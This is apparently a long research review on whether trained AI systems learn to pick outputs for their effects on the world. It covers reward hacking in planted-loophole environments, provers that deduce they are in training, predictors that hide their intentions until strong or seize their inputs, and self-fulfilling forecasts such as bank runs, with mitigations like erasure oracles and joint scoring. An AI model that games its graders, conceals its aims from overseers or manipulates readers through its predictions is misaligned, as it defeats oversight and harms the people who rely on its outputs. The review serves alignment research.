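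In the self-grading environment, the models found the exploit by chance, received a reward for using it, and then used it more often. As with Arbital's Pong program, learning this way doesn't require predicting an output's effects, so the models could have learned a habit that only looks like choosing outputs for their effects.

Other results from the same team are harder to explain by a separate habit for each loophole. Models that had learned one exploit could often apply it to new tasks and found further exploits more quickly, and a "student" model trained on a cheating "teacher" cheated more often. The models may have learned something general about getting a score without doing the work, though a set of tricks that happened to work in several environments would produce the same results. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, the experiments don't show how common loopholes are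 in ordinary training.

A fixed habit is enough to score well when the grader is always the same, but when graders differ in what they overlook, a model does better if it can predict what a particular grader will accept. Varied graders therefore favour models that represent how their outputs affect graders. Training rewards choosing outputs for their effect on the score. Whether a model also chooses them for other effects, such as a grader's later decision to buy the product, depends on how it generalizes, unless those effects also feed back into training.

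Running costs also bring consequences back in, but more weakly. A commenter on Gillen and Barnett's report expected some of the pressure on an AI to come from outside its task, such as from the cost of computation, but thought it would be orders of magnitude weaker than the pressure from the task itself.

### What a prover could infer from its theorems

A model trained on formal proofs can learn almost nothing about the world from its grader, which is a program with fixed rules, but it can still learn something from the choice of theorems. Ngo suggested training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps set by an adversarial process, and expected that it could become far better than people without acquiring goals about real-world outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was probably underestimating how much different abilities share. He argued that people prove theorems with the same reasoning they use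 to chip handaxes and deal with other people, so skill at proofs might generalize to those things too.

Yudkowsky nevertheless considered formal proof the most promising exception. Human mathematics involves goals, since people prove one result on the way to another, but a separate search program, like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero, could guide the proof and might not need to reflect on itself. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that superhuman formal proof without agency would be much easier to build than other powerful systems, and said he would pursue it immediately if a machine-readable proof could save the world.

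In the same conversation, however, Yudkowsky suspected that the ability to infer the causes of observations, which science requires, might be inseparable from mathematics. A reader of the published transcript imagined developers training a model on theorems until it became a superintelligence. The model might then try to work out where the theorems came from and why it received these ones. Their distribution would contain many hints about the process that selected them, and from those hints the model might deduce that it is an AI in training on Earth. The reader compared this to deducing general relativity from the shape of a bent blade of grass.

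A respondent in the thread said this depends on how superintelligent the system is and how its builders implement it. The respondent would not be surprised if a mind that did not generalize beyond theorems were far superhuman at proving them, provided the theorems were traditional mathematics and not stand-ins for real-world computations, such as working out what GPT-4 would say about something.

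The theorems probably contain enough evidence for a prover to infer that people chose them. People find only a tiny, peculiar fraction of all provable statements interesting. If each theorem gave just a hundredth of a bit of evidence for human selection over the best rival explanation, a million theorems would give ten thousand bits. But this evidence would mostly be about whoever chose the theorems. A prover would still have to infer that it is a program and that somebody will read its proofs.

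Training could reward the first steps of this inference. A student who knows that a question comes from a three-hour exam will look for a short solution, and a prover could also benefit from knowing how its theorems were selected. The benefit would be greatest in a setup like Ngo's, where the setter may choose problems close to the limit of the prover's ability. But a prover would get most of the benefit from a rough sense of which theorems tend to appear and how long their proofs are, which it could have without knowing that Earth exists.

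Even if the prover made the complete deduction, it would gain only knowledge of the world. It would have an output-effect model if it also worked out what happens to its proofs, and effect-sensitive choice would require a preference that extends outside mathematics. Barnett compared the prover to people who discover that they live in a simulation and could easily form goals about the world outside it, such as making sure nobody switches them off. But those people would already have wanted to stay alive. A separate forum discussion about theorem provers suggested that an AI's learned preference for solving theorems might generalize into preferences about the world, so that it tries to get more computing power or easier questions. The inference argument needs a preference of this kind, which the prover could not get from the theorems themselves.

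The claim that provers learn direct mappings did not cover mathematics about the real world or the AI itself. A company could easily introduce both by asking a prover to verify the software that handles customer orders, and then the software that runs the prover. The correct answers would still be consequence-independent, but the prover would learn much more about its own situation.

### Does prediction require goal-directed search?

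The broadest argument is about general problem-solving, whatever the subject of the task. Suppose there are $N$ possible obstacles, each takes $c$ units of effort to solve, and a system will meet $n$ of them. Preparing for all of them in advance takes $Nc$ units, while solving them as they arise takes $nc$. With a million possible obstacles and ten actual ones, the second method takes 100,000 times less effort. Gillen and Barnett conclude that training will favour systems that store the desired outcome and work out how to reach it as obstacles arise.

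*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a transcript of a student interviewing a physics professor to argue that predicting text can require reasoning. To predict the professor's answer, a model must predict the professor's silent thoughts, including how they understand the question and apply physics to it. A model that can do this for a new question must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. By the same argument, predicting someone who plans requires planning. But the plan serves the goals of the person in the text, so the predictor learns how people pursue goals without gaining a reason to pursue those goals itself.

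Another version of the argument applies even when the text is about rocks. It starts from a predictor's choices about what to attend to, as did the argument that Cohen and Hutter tried to refute. According to the supplement, a predictor can also be expected to need internal parts that steer its attention. A forum post on oracles adds that if such a predictor became able to hack its own hardware for more computing power, it would naturally generalize to using that ability to improve its accuracy too. The post's author treated this as a default assumption and was not confident of it.

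The supplement goes further and argues that the best way to predict something is often to steer the world until the prediction comes true, as a scientist does when designing and running a new experiment. In the forum post's example, a model that predicts a camera's input could achieve perfect accuracy by seizing the camera and sending itself a blank image forever.

A commenter on the post replied that developers fit predictors to past observations and do not reward them for changing future ones. The performative risk from the first section, $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$, makes the reply precise. If the model's weights $\theta$ influence the data, and $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of a data point $z$ under that influence, then the gradient is

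$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first term improves predictions of the world as it is, while the second rewards making the world easier to predict. If the data are a file of old camera images, $p_\theta$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the second term is zero and training does not reward a tendency to seize cameras. Self-fulfilling predictions arise only when announcing a prediction can change the data.

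The post's author accepted that the training data were fixed but gave another reason to worry. A goal-directed predictor behaves exactly like a harmless one while it is too weak to influence anything, and once it is strong enough, it also hides its intentions during training. The commenter replied that this reasoning would support any hidden behaviour. A predictor that works perfectly in training and afterwards only crashes, or displays a picture of a paperclip, has the same loss, so a low loss gives no special reason to expect a predictor that plans to change the world.

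The commenter also doubted that training could produce such a model gradually. An early, imperfect version would sometimes mistake training for real use and try to influence events, which would make it less accurate, so training would discourage the behavior. It is also easier for a model to learn not to plan to influence the world than to learn to do so without ever getting caught.

This reply is convincing about predictors that learn to steer the world during pretraining. It is weaker against a planner that never finds an apparent opportunity to do so in the training data and so never makes a mistake. It also doesn't apply to the steering of attention, since better attention does lower the loss on a fixed file. But steering attention has consequences only inside the computation, and Cohen and Hutter's argument explains why a system might model those consequences without modelling Earth's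 response.

The remaining disagreement is over how small a change would turn planning within the computation into planning about the world. Yudkowsky compared a system that plans only within the computation to one that has only ever driven red cars, whose skills would carry over almost unchanged if something pointed it at a blue one. Ngo thought that self-modelling, which nearly every organism does, is very hard for an AI to stumble upon without strong optimization pressure. Yudkowsky distinguished between an AI that must model itself to do science and one that comes very close to modelling itself and could easily stumble into it, especially if self-modelling were even slightly useful.

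Later training may create pressure to represent the effects of outputs. The supplement calls the question about pure prediction moot, because developers now also train models to complete tasks. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of ChatGPT telling a dirty joke. The model might predict that the joke most likely ends in a swear word, but it will often choose a different punchline because developers have trained it not to swear. This is a limited kind of steering, since the model can avoid a word without predicting that anyone will take offence. By contrast, if a model were trained to get refunds from a real company, the result would depend on how the company's staff responded to its messages, so a model that could predict their responses would succeed more often.

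## What mathematics says a capable policy must contain

A model trained to get refunds might also succeed through many good habits, without predicting anyone's response. Whether skill at reaching goals requires knowledge of what actions lead to is partly a mathematical question. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an early answer, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof establishes much less. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible follows a fixed rule from states to actions. That rule counts as the model even if it prescribes the same action in every state. The paper proves a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals.

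### Goals, depth and failure rate

Their setting is a *controlled Markov process* with finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$, there is a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the state exactly and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history. Richens and colleagues count any estimate of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error as a world model, because one can use it to simulate a course of action.

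A simple goal specifies some states or actions and when the agent must reach them, which can be now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several such goals in order, and the *goal depth* $n$ is the number of goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a long series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

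The *failure rate* $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}\mid \pi,\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid \pi',\psi)$$

If the best possible robot would get the machine dealt with 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must manage at least 72%. Theorem 1 concerns any agent that meets this condition for some $n>1$. Its policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

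$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

### Reading the model out with either-or questions

The proof gives a procedure for learning about the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push, and an observer wants to learn this probability from the robot. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than $k$ times in ten pushes. The turn commits the robot to one alternative and has no effect on the door.

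When $k$ is 2, a competent robot turns right, because ten pushes will almost certainly open the door more than twice. When $k$ is 9, it turns left. The best choice changes at $k=7$, because the probability of at most $k$ openings rises from about 0.35 at $k=6$ to about 0.62 at $k=7$. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7 for the chance that a push opens the door. The observer can get this estimate from the robot's first turns, without watching the door. A robot with a failure rate above zero may pick the less likely alternative when the two probabilities are close, which makes the switching point less clear.

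Each push takes two sub-goals, getting to the door to push it and then seeing the required result. The first turn takes one more, so $N$ pushes need a goal depth of $2N+1$. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/(0.9(n-1))}$, which gives:

| Goal depth $n$ | Attempts | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.75 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 |

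The first row gives no useful information, because a depth of 2 leaves no room for even one attempt and a guess of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5. At a depth of 101, the estimate must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57.

Greater depth can make up for poor performance, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.99 would let us estimate the same probability just as accurately at a depth of about 9,000. The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate. For a transition probability of 0.01, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may act as though the event never happens. The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal of the given depth, because the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals.

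Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well on average. Because the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, the experiment tests the procedure but doesn't show whether a network without a built-in model acquires one.

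### Agents that care only about the next step

Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is optimal for every goal of reaching one of a given set of states on the next step. No procedure can recover a useful bound on an individual transition probability from such an agent's policy. The best guarantee is that the error is at most 1, which is true of any guess.

Suppose two houses each have a lamp and two buttons. In the first house, the lamp has a 0.1 probability of being lit after a press of either button. In the second, the probability is 0.9. Whether the goal is a lit or a dark lamp at the next step, the two buttons are equally good in both houses. "Always press left" is therefore optimal in both, and an observer who sees an agent do this can't tell which house it is in. The proof works the same way. For any probability between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which all actions have the same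 results, so every choice is optimal.

With a deeper goal, the best first press differs between the houses. If the agent must either press left and then see the lamp lit at most twice in ten further presses, or press right and then see it lit more than twice, it should press left in the first house and right in the second.

Short-sighted behaviour can still reveal something under Theorem 2. If the buttons differ and the agent always presses left when the goal is a lit lamp, then left must be at least as likely to light it as right. This ranks the two probabilities but doesn't limit the value of either one.

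*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward reveals about its environment. An observer starts out considering all possible environments equally likely, then learns which policy is best. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer gains exactly $20\log_2 5$ bits of information, or about 46. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, including rewards that add up over an unlimited future, so a long horizon alone is not enough to reveal the whole environment. A list of the best action in each state also takes about 46 bits to write down, though it contains no predictions.

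### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends Theorem 1 to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin could have a failure rate of one half and reveal nothing. For $N$ attempts the error is at most

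$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac{1}{N},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 attempts, this comes to 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that does not randomize.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomize. In the original proof, the alternative "at most seven openings in ten pushes" covers 968 sequences of results. Cifuentes instead asks the agent to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures, so each goal has only two sequences.

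The extension to partial observation is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can wander at random until it happens to complete the attempts, and may achieve the goal without knowing it. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely, and that depends on the true transition probability. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if goals refer to observations instead. If every state gives the same observation, an optimal agent doesn't need to know anything about the transitions. Penalizing slow agents might also break the result.

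This limit matters for a theorem prover, which observes theorems and perhaps a checker's messages but not the mathematicians who read its work. Goals such as "the checker accepts" concern what the prover observes, so the extension does not show that an agent good at achieving them must represent anything about those readers.

### What the recovered model describes

Theorem 1 guarantees a model of whatever environment the goals are in. For a chess program, the states could be positions and the transitions could be the opponent's replies. A program that could pursue a wide range of deep goals on the board would then have to contain information about how its opponents play, but it would not have to represent consequences outside the game. Chess fits the theorem imperfectly, because the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other and pawns never move backwards. The environment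 would therefore have to include setting up a new game.

The theorem would yield a model of output effects only if the environment included the readers and the goals were about them. For example, the agent might choose between trying to get at most twenty of the next fifty referees to accept a proof and trying to get more than twenty. If it reliably chose well, its choices would reveal how likely referees are to accept. But *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that this kind of theorem extracts the model from a policy that takes the task as an explicit input.

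A prover accepts only theorems as input, so nobody can ask it the question about referees. The agents in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* receive no label for their task, and any information they have about their environment has to be in their memory of what has happened so far.

An assistant that uses tools and carries out long tasks for people comes much closer to meeting the conditions of Theorem 1. If it were good at a wide enough range of such tasks, its policy would have to contain information about how people respond to its messages. This supports Gillen's claim that useful capabilities require a model of why actions lead to outcomes, at least for systems that act in the world.

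No real assistant would be good at everything, though. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that an agent that looks only at the current state, never randomizes and falls short of optimal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals get deeper. The paper replaces the general guarantee with one for single transitions. If the agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, its policy determines an accurate estimate of that transition, however badly it does elsewhere. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) contains a similar theorem, in which competence at a limited set of aims implies a world model that covers only the actions relevant to them. An assistant might therefore need to know how shop staff answer refund requests but not how anyone reacts to its proofs.

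### Tasks whose answers do not depend on the next state

Theorem 2 doesn't cover consequence-independent tasks either. The agent in the lamp example succeeds or fails depending on what the lamp does after the button press, whereas a proof step is right or wrong before anything happens. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, "write a valid next step" is a goal that the action itself must satisfy now. An agent can achieve it with probability 1 in every environment by picking an action from the right set. Success doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a policy that is perfect at such goals is compatible with any environment and doesn't even rank two actions by their effects.

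An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), comes closer to these tasks. It studies "unmediated" decisions, which have no influence on anything that affects the score. Classification is its standard example. Suppose a system diagnoses diseases from symptoms and keeps giving the best possible answers after many kinds of change, such as a disease becoming more common or a drug hiding a symptom. Suppose also that the system is told which change has occurred each time. For almost all such tasks, an observer could then reconstruct from its answers which variables cause which others, and how strongly. If the answers are only nearly the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate.

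The reconstruction covers the variables that affect the score, such as the disease and the symptoms. It leaves out how the patient reacts to the diagnosis, because by assumption nothing the answer influences can affect the score. A system may therefore have to learn a causal world model to do a consequence-independent task well under changing conditions, without having to learn anything about the effects of its own answers.

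The result applies only if the best policy depends on how the environment is distributed, so it does not cover a theorem prover, because a valid proof remains valid however often the theorem comes up. Next-word prediction meets this condition because the text so far does not determine the next word. A predictor that adapted to enough changes in how people write would have to model the causes of their writing, but not how they respond to its predictions.

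### Recoverable from the policy, represented in the network

A network's weights and architecture fix its policy, so any information that an observer can recover from the policy must be in the network in some form, though that form may be nothing like a model. An agent could do well on the either-or questions about the door by storing the number 7, the point at which to switch. An observer who knows that the agent is competent can calculate a probability from that number. The agent need not be able to use the number to answer a different question, such as how long the door will take to open.

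Storing answers becomes much less plausible as the range of goals grows. Gillen and Barnett made the same argument about obstacles. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially with $n$. This argument is about capacity and is not part of the theorem. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Their procedure also recovers the environment's actual probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them.

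The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an excellent world model but a poor planner would fail many goals, so an observer who saw only its choices would underestimate what it knows. Researchers might still find the world model by examining the network's internal activations.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses the agent's internals somewhat more directly, by considering which situations its memory must distinguish. For example, two customers may send the same message, though their earlier messages make one 90% likely to cancel and the other 10% likely. An agent has to bet on whether each will cancel. If its memory is the same in both cases, it bets the same way on both and wins with probability 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, an average of 0.5. The best possible agent wins with probability 0.9 on both, so the first agent's average is 44%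 lower. Any agent that does better than the first must have a memory that differs between the two customers.

Nayebi proves that optimal answers to simple yes-or-no bets don't always reveal the probabilities behind them, since an agent bets the same way on an event whether its chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Asking the agent to compare the event with lotteries of various known odds does reveal the probability. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Formal proof doesn't test how readers respond, so skill at it doesn't require a prover to tell a sympathetic reader from a hostile one.

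The prover may still have such a distinction. Theorem 2 shows that an agent can be optimal at next-step goals without information about individual transition probabilities, but an agent with a complete world model could make the same choices. A prover built on a language model could likewise have kept what it learned about readers from human writing. Concluding that the prover lacks the distinction requires either a further claim about what training favours, such as the commenter's claim that the direct mapping is simpler, or an examination of the internals of trained networks.

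## Predictions that can change what they predict

Suppose developers train a predictor on the histories of thousands of banks, all from a time when nobody published forecasts about individual banks. The task is consequence-independent because the predictor's outputs can't change whether a bank suffered a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. A newspaper then uses the trained predictor to print the probability of a run on a bank that is still open. Some of the bank's depositors read the newspaper, so the correct forecast now depends on which forecast the newspaper prints.

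The old histories don't determine how the predictor will treat its own influence, as Rubi and Johannes point out for historical data in general. A *consequence-blind* predictor ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it describes, while a *consequence-aware* predictor takes that connection into account. Both fit the histories equally well because, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes, no training example rewards or penalizes a predictor for allowing for its influence. But internet text includes many people working out how others will react to their forecasts, and a language model could learn to reason the same way about its own.

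### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose the bank has a 0.10 probability of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. A forecast below 0.5 leaves this unchanged, but a forecast of 0.5 or more frightens enough depositors to raise it to 0.95. If $p$ is the printed forecast, the probability of a run after it appears is

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}0.10 & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 0.95 & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

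A forecast is *self-fulfilling*, or a fixed point, if $f(p)=p$. Here, 0.10 and 0.95 are both fixed points. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong, because the probability would stay at 0.10.

Suppose the developers score the predictor by log loss, the usual penalty for probabilistic forecasts. The expected loss from printing $p$ is

$$\Lambda(p)=-f(p)\ln p-\big(1-f(p)\big)\ln(1-p)$$

The expected loss is about 0.33 at a forecast of 0.10 and 0.20 at 0.95, and every other forecast has a higher expected loss than the fixed point on the same side of the threshold. An aware predictor that minimizes its expected loss therefore outputs 0.95, and the bank probably suffers a run. This can happen even if the predictor has no preference about whether a run happens, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A blind predictor treats the probability of a run as independent of its forecast and outputs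 0.10.

An aware predictor might instead report its own estimate of the probability. Rubi and Johannes point out that this would do equally well in training. The predictor could output either 0.10 or 0.95, since each is accurate once printed, and which one it chose would depend on something else, such as where its calculation happened to start.

| Predictor | Forecast for a similar bank in the old data | Printed forecast | Expected loss once printed |
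|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Aware, reports its estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 or 0.95 | 0.33 or 0.20 |
| Aware, minimizes expected loss | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting rather than loss minimization. Both require estimating the probability, but a loss minimizer must also work out which report would score best, and this extra step never changes the answer in training. The argument is fairly strong because loss minimization includes everything honest reporting does, just as the prover that forecasts its readers' reactions does extra work and then gives the same proof it would have given without the forecast. But an honest predictor can harm the depositors too. If its calculation starts at 0.6, it ends at 0.95, and the newspaper causes a bank run that nobody intended.

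Real depositors would not all react at one threshold. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother bank run:

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The paper proves that a predictor that chooses among fixed points by its score will choose the lowest or the highest, so it would never choose 0.6. It also proves that the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. In this bank run, that forecast is about 0.97 under log loss, although the probability of a run after it appears is only about 0.94. Its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the accurate forecast of 0.9, because a higher forecast frightens more depositors and makes the run more certain.

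A predictor that optimizes only for its accuracy score can therefore give inaccurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues measured this inaccuracy in 948 randomly generated worlds, each with five possible outcomes, where forecasts were graded with a quadratic score. The distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true list averaged 0.10.

### Why full blindness is safest but unlikely by default

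A blind predictor treats the rest of the world as fixed, with only one correct forecast. It has no futures to choose between and no incentive to manipulate anyone. Rubi and Johannes therefore consider full blindness ideal for safety, but they think it unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to structure training to make it more likely.

A fully blind predictor must ignore two kinds of connection between its forecast and the world. The printed number can cause depositors to act, and it can also be evidence about other systems that reason in the same way. Rubi and Johannes call the second connection acausal. If two newspapers use copies of the same predictor, one copy's output reveals what the other will output, even if neither affects the other. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces predictors that consider only causal effects, since past outcomes were the same whatever the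 predictor output. But a predictor that also considered acausal connections would have behaved the same way on that data.

Myopia would not solve the problem either. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post on how AI systems might come to care about the long term, calls a model myopic if it cares only about the current training episode. In the bank example, printing 0.95 improves the score of that very forecast, so a predictor that cared only about the current question would still print it. One of the Underspecification post's two authors wrote in a comment that myopia is more likely than not to arise by default, but that no gradient pushes towards it and nobody can currently test for it.

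A blind predictor with an accurate world model faces a further difficulty, because that model includes the newspaper's forecasting system. To predict what depositors will do, the predictor has to predict what that system will output, and the system is itself predicting what depositors will do. If the predictor follows this nesting far enough, it may output a fixed point without comparing it with other fixed points. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the inner system with a simpler one that outputs fixed probabilities, which leaves a single answer. Someone still has to choose those probabilities, and in the bank example the forecast is 0.10 if the inner system outputs 0.10 but 0.95 if it outputs 0.6.

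*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls consequence-blindness "somewhat nebulous" because a prediction can affect its own outcome through so many channels. The people who asked for it may react to it. Other AI systems may predict it and act on their predictions. A predictor might cooperate with past or future versions of itself. A prediction can also change which questions people ask next, and how many. The paper presents this list as incomplete and leaves open whether realistic training favours a predictor that ignores all of these channels. It also expresses doubt that developers could control which decision theory a predictor learns, if decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

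Cohen and Hutter's subagent argument suggests that a model that has only learned to predict text would not represent causal effects, but the argument is weaker for a deployed system that is told in its prompt that a newspaper will print its answer.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024), a later paper by the Rubi of the earlier post, lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence even though no gradient passes through the effects of its predictions. The model might itself search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, might favour influential predictors. A model trained on purely historical data might generalize to exploiting its influence once it knows it can affect the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models without gradient-based training.

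### Scoring only the hidden forecasts

A *factual* predictor forecasts what will happen, and a *counterfactual* predictor forecasts what would happen in a world where it had no influence. A counterfactual predictor may not be blind, because it could still know that people will read its answer, and slant its description of the imaginary world to influence them. Rubi and Johannes conclude that counterfactual prediction adds safety only to the extent that it makes the predictor blind.

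Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to train such a predictor. For each question, there is a small probability of an *erasure*, in which nobody sees the answer. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the predictor receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. For an answer $o$ about a quantity $F$, the reward is

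$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $S$ is the score and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Only hidden answers earn anything, and a hidden answer can't influence its readers because it has none. The best answer is therefore the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. For the bank this is a forecast of 0.10, whatever depositors would have done on reading 0.95.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on predictions nobody saw, but not on those people saw. A factual predictor would have to output 10.5 for the same company,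 since $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 10.5=10.5$.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this makes the answer describe the wrong world, because the person who asked always intended to read it. In one example, a startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the predictor announces nothing. Announcing 0.4 discourages the founder and investors, which lowers the chance to about 0.31, while announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be self-fulfilling. Heitzig sees the danger in the predictor's freedom to choose among several self-fulfilling answers, and does not want to remove the forecast's influence, since people consult predictors in order to act on their forecasts.

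In Heitzig's solution, the predictor reports a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice. The rule selects the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of the set and acting on it. For the bank with the threshold, the set contains only 0.10, because printing nothing and printing 0.10 both lead to 0.10. For the startup, it contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer gives the startup the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which is less useful to the founder but does not favour the pessimistic outcome. The designers still have to choose between the two rules, but they do so in advance and in public.

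Developers could try to get a counterfactual forecast from a language model by writing a prompt that describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. The prompt could make the situation less suspicious by saying that people had committed to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produced a particular value. The paper is still generally pessimistic about this approach, partly because the world the model is predicting may contain other predictors.

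### Repeated questions and rival predictors

Hidden scoring works only if an erased answer has no influence. When the answer to an important question is erased, people will probably rephrase the question and ask again, and the same predictor is likely to give a similar answer. If people act on that second answer, the predictor has helped cause the outcome used to score the hidden one. Rubi and Johannes describe this as information about hidden predictions leaking into the world, where it contaminates the training signal and pushes the predictor towards fixed points.

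Using several predictors can cause the same problem even if each is scored only on its hidden forecasts. Suppose two newspapers use such predictors to forecast runs on the same bank, and depositors panic if either newspaper prints 0.5 or more. When the first forecast is hidden, depositors still read the second. If the second is 0.95, the probability of a run is 0.95, so the best hidden forecast for the first predictor is also 0.95, and vice versa. The predictors can therefore settle on both forecasting 0.95 or both forecasting 0.10, so hiding one forecast at a time brings back the two fixed points it was meant to remove. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual predictor about semiconductor prices.

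If the two predictors are copies of each other and take acausal connections into account, they could also prefer the worse outcome. Each could reason that its copy will output the same number, and that 0.95 gives both a lower expected loss.

Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then assume that people read the second one's answer. Supposing that the predictor doesn't exist doesn't help either, because people who want an answer would presumably build another one. A commenter on the Underspecification post proposed a world in which, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read any predictor's output, so building another would be pointless. Rubi and Johannes think that only a world in which predictors do not and cannot exist would be enough, and nobody knows how to train for that, because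 real questions never resolve in such a world.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Here there are always few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast of 0.9 therefore leads to few cases and a forecast of 0.2 leads to many, so no forecast matches the outcome it leads to.

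The predictor can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each response. "Many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. For the bank, separate forecasts for whether or not the central bank lends it money would not be enough, because depositors would still react to the forecast.

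Conditional forecasts also create a new opportunity for manipulation, since the predictor can influence which action people choose. Hudson describes a case in which a decision maker wants an outcome that has a 0.5 chance under one action and a 0.25 chance under another. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes the better action and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69. If it reports a chance of 0.2 for the better action, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the expected loss falls to 0.56 because the outcome is easier to predict.

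Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. Steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action then raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so none improves its score by doing so. Hudson proves that, if every predictor knows the true probabilities, in equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. In a toy environment, training with this scoring also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive for it.

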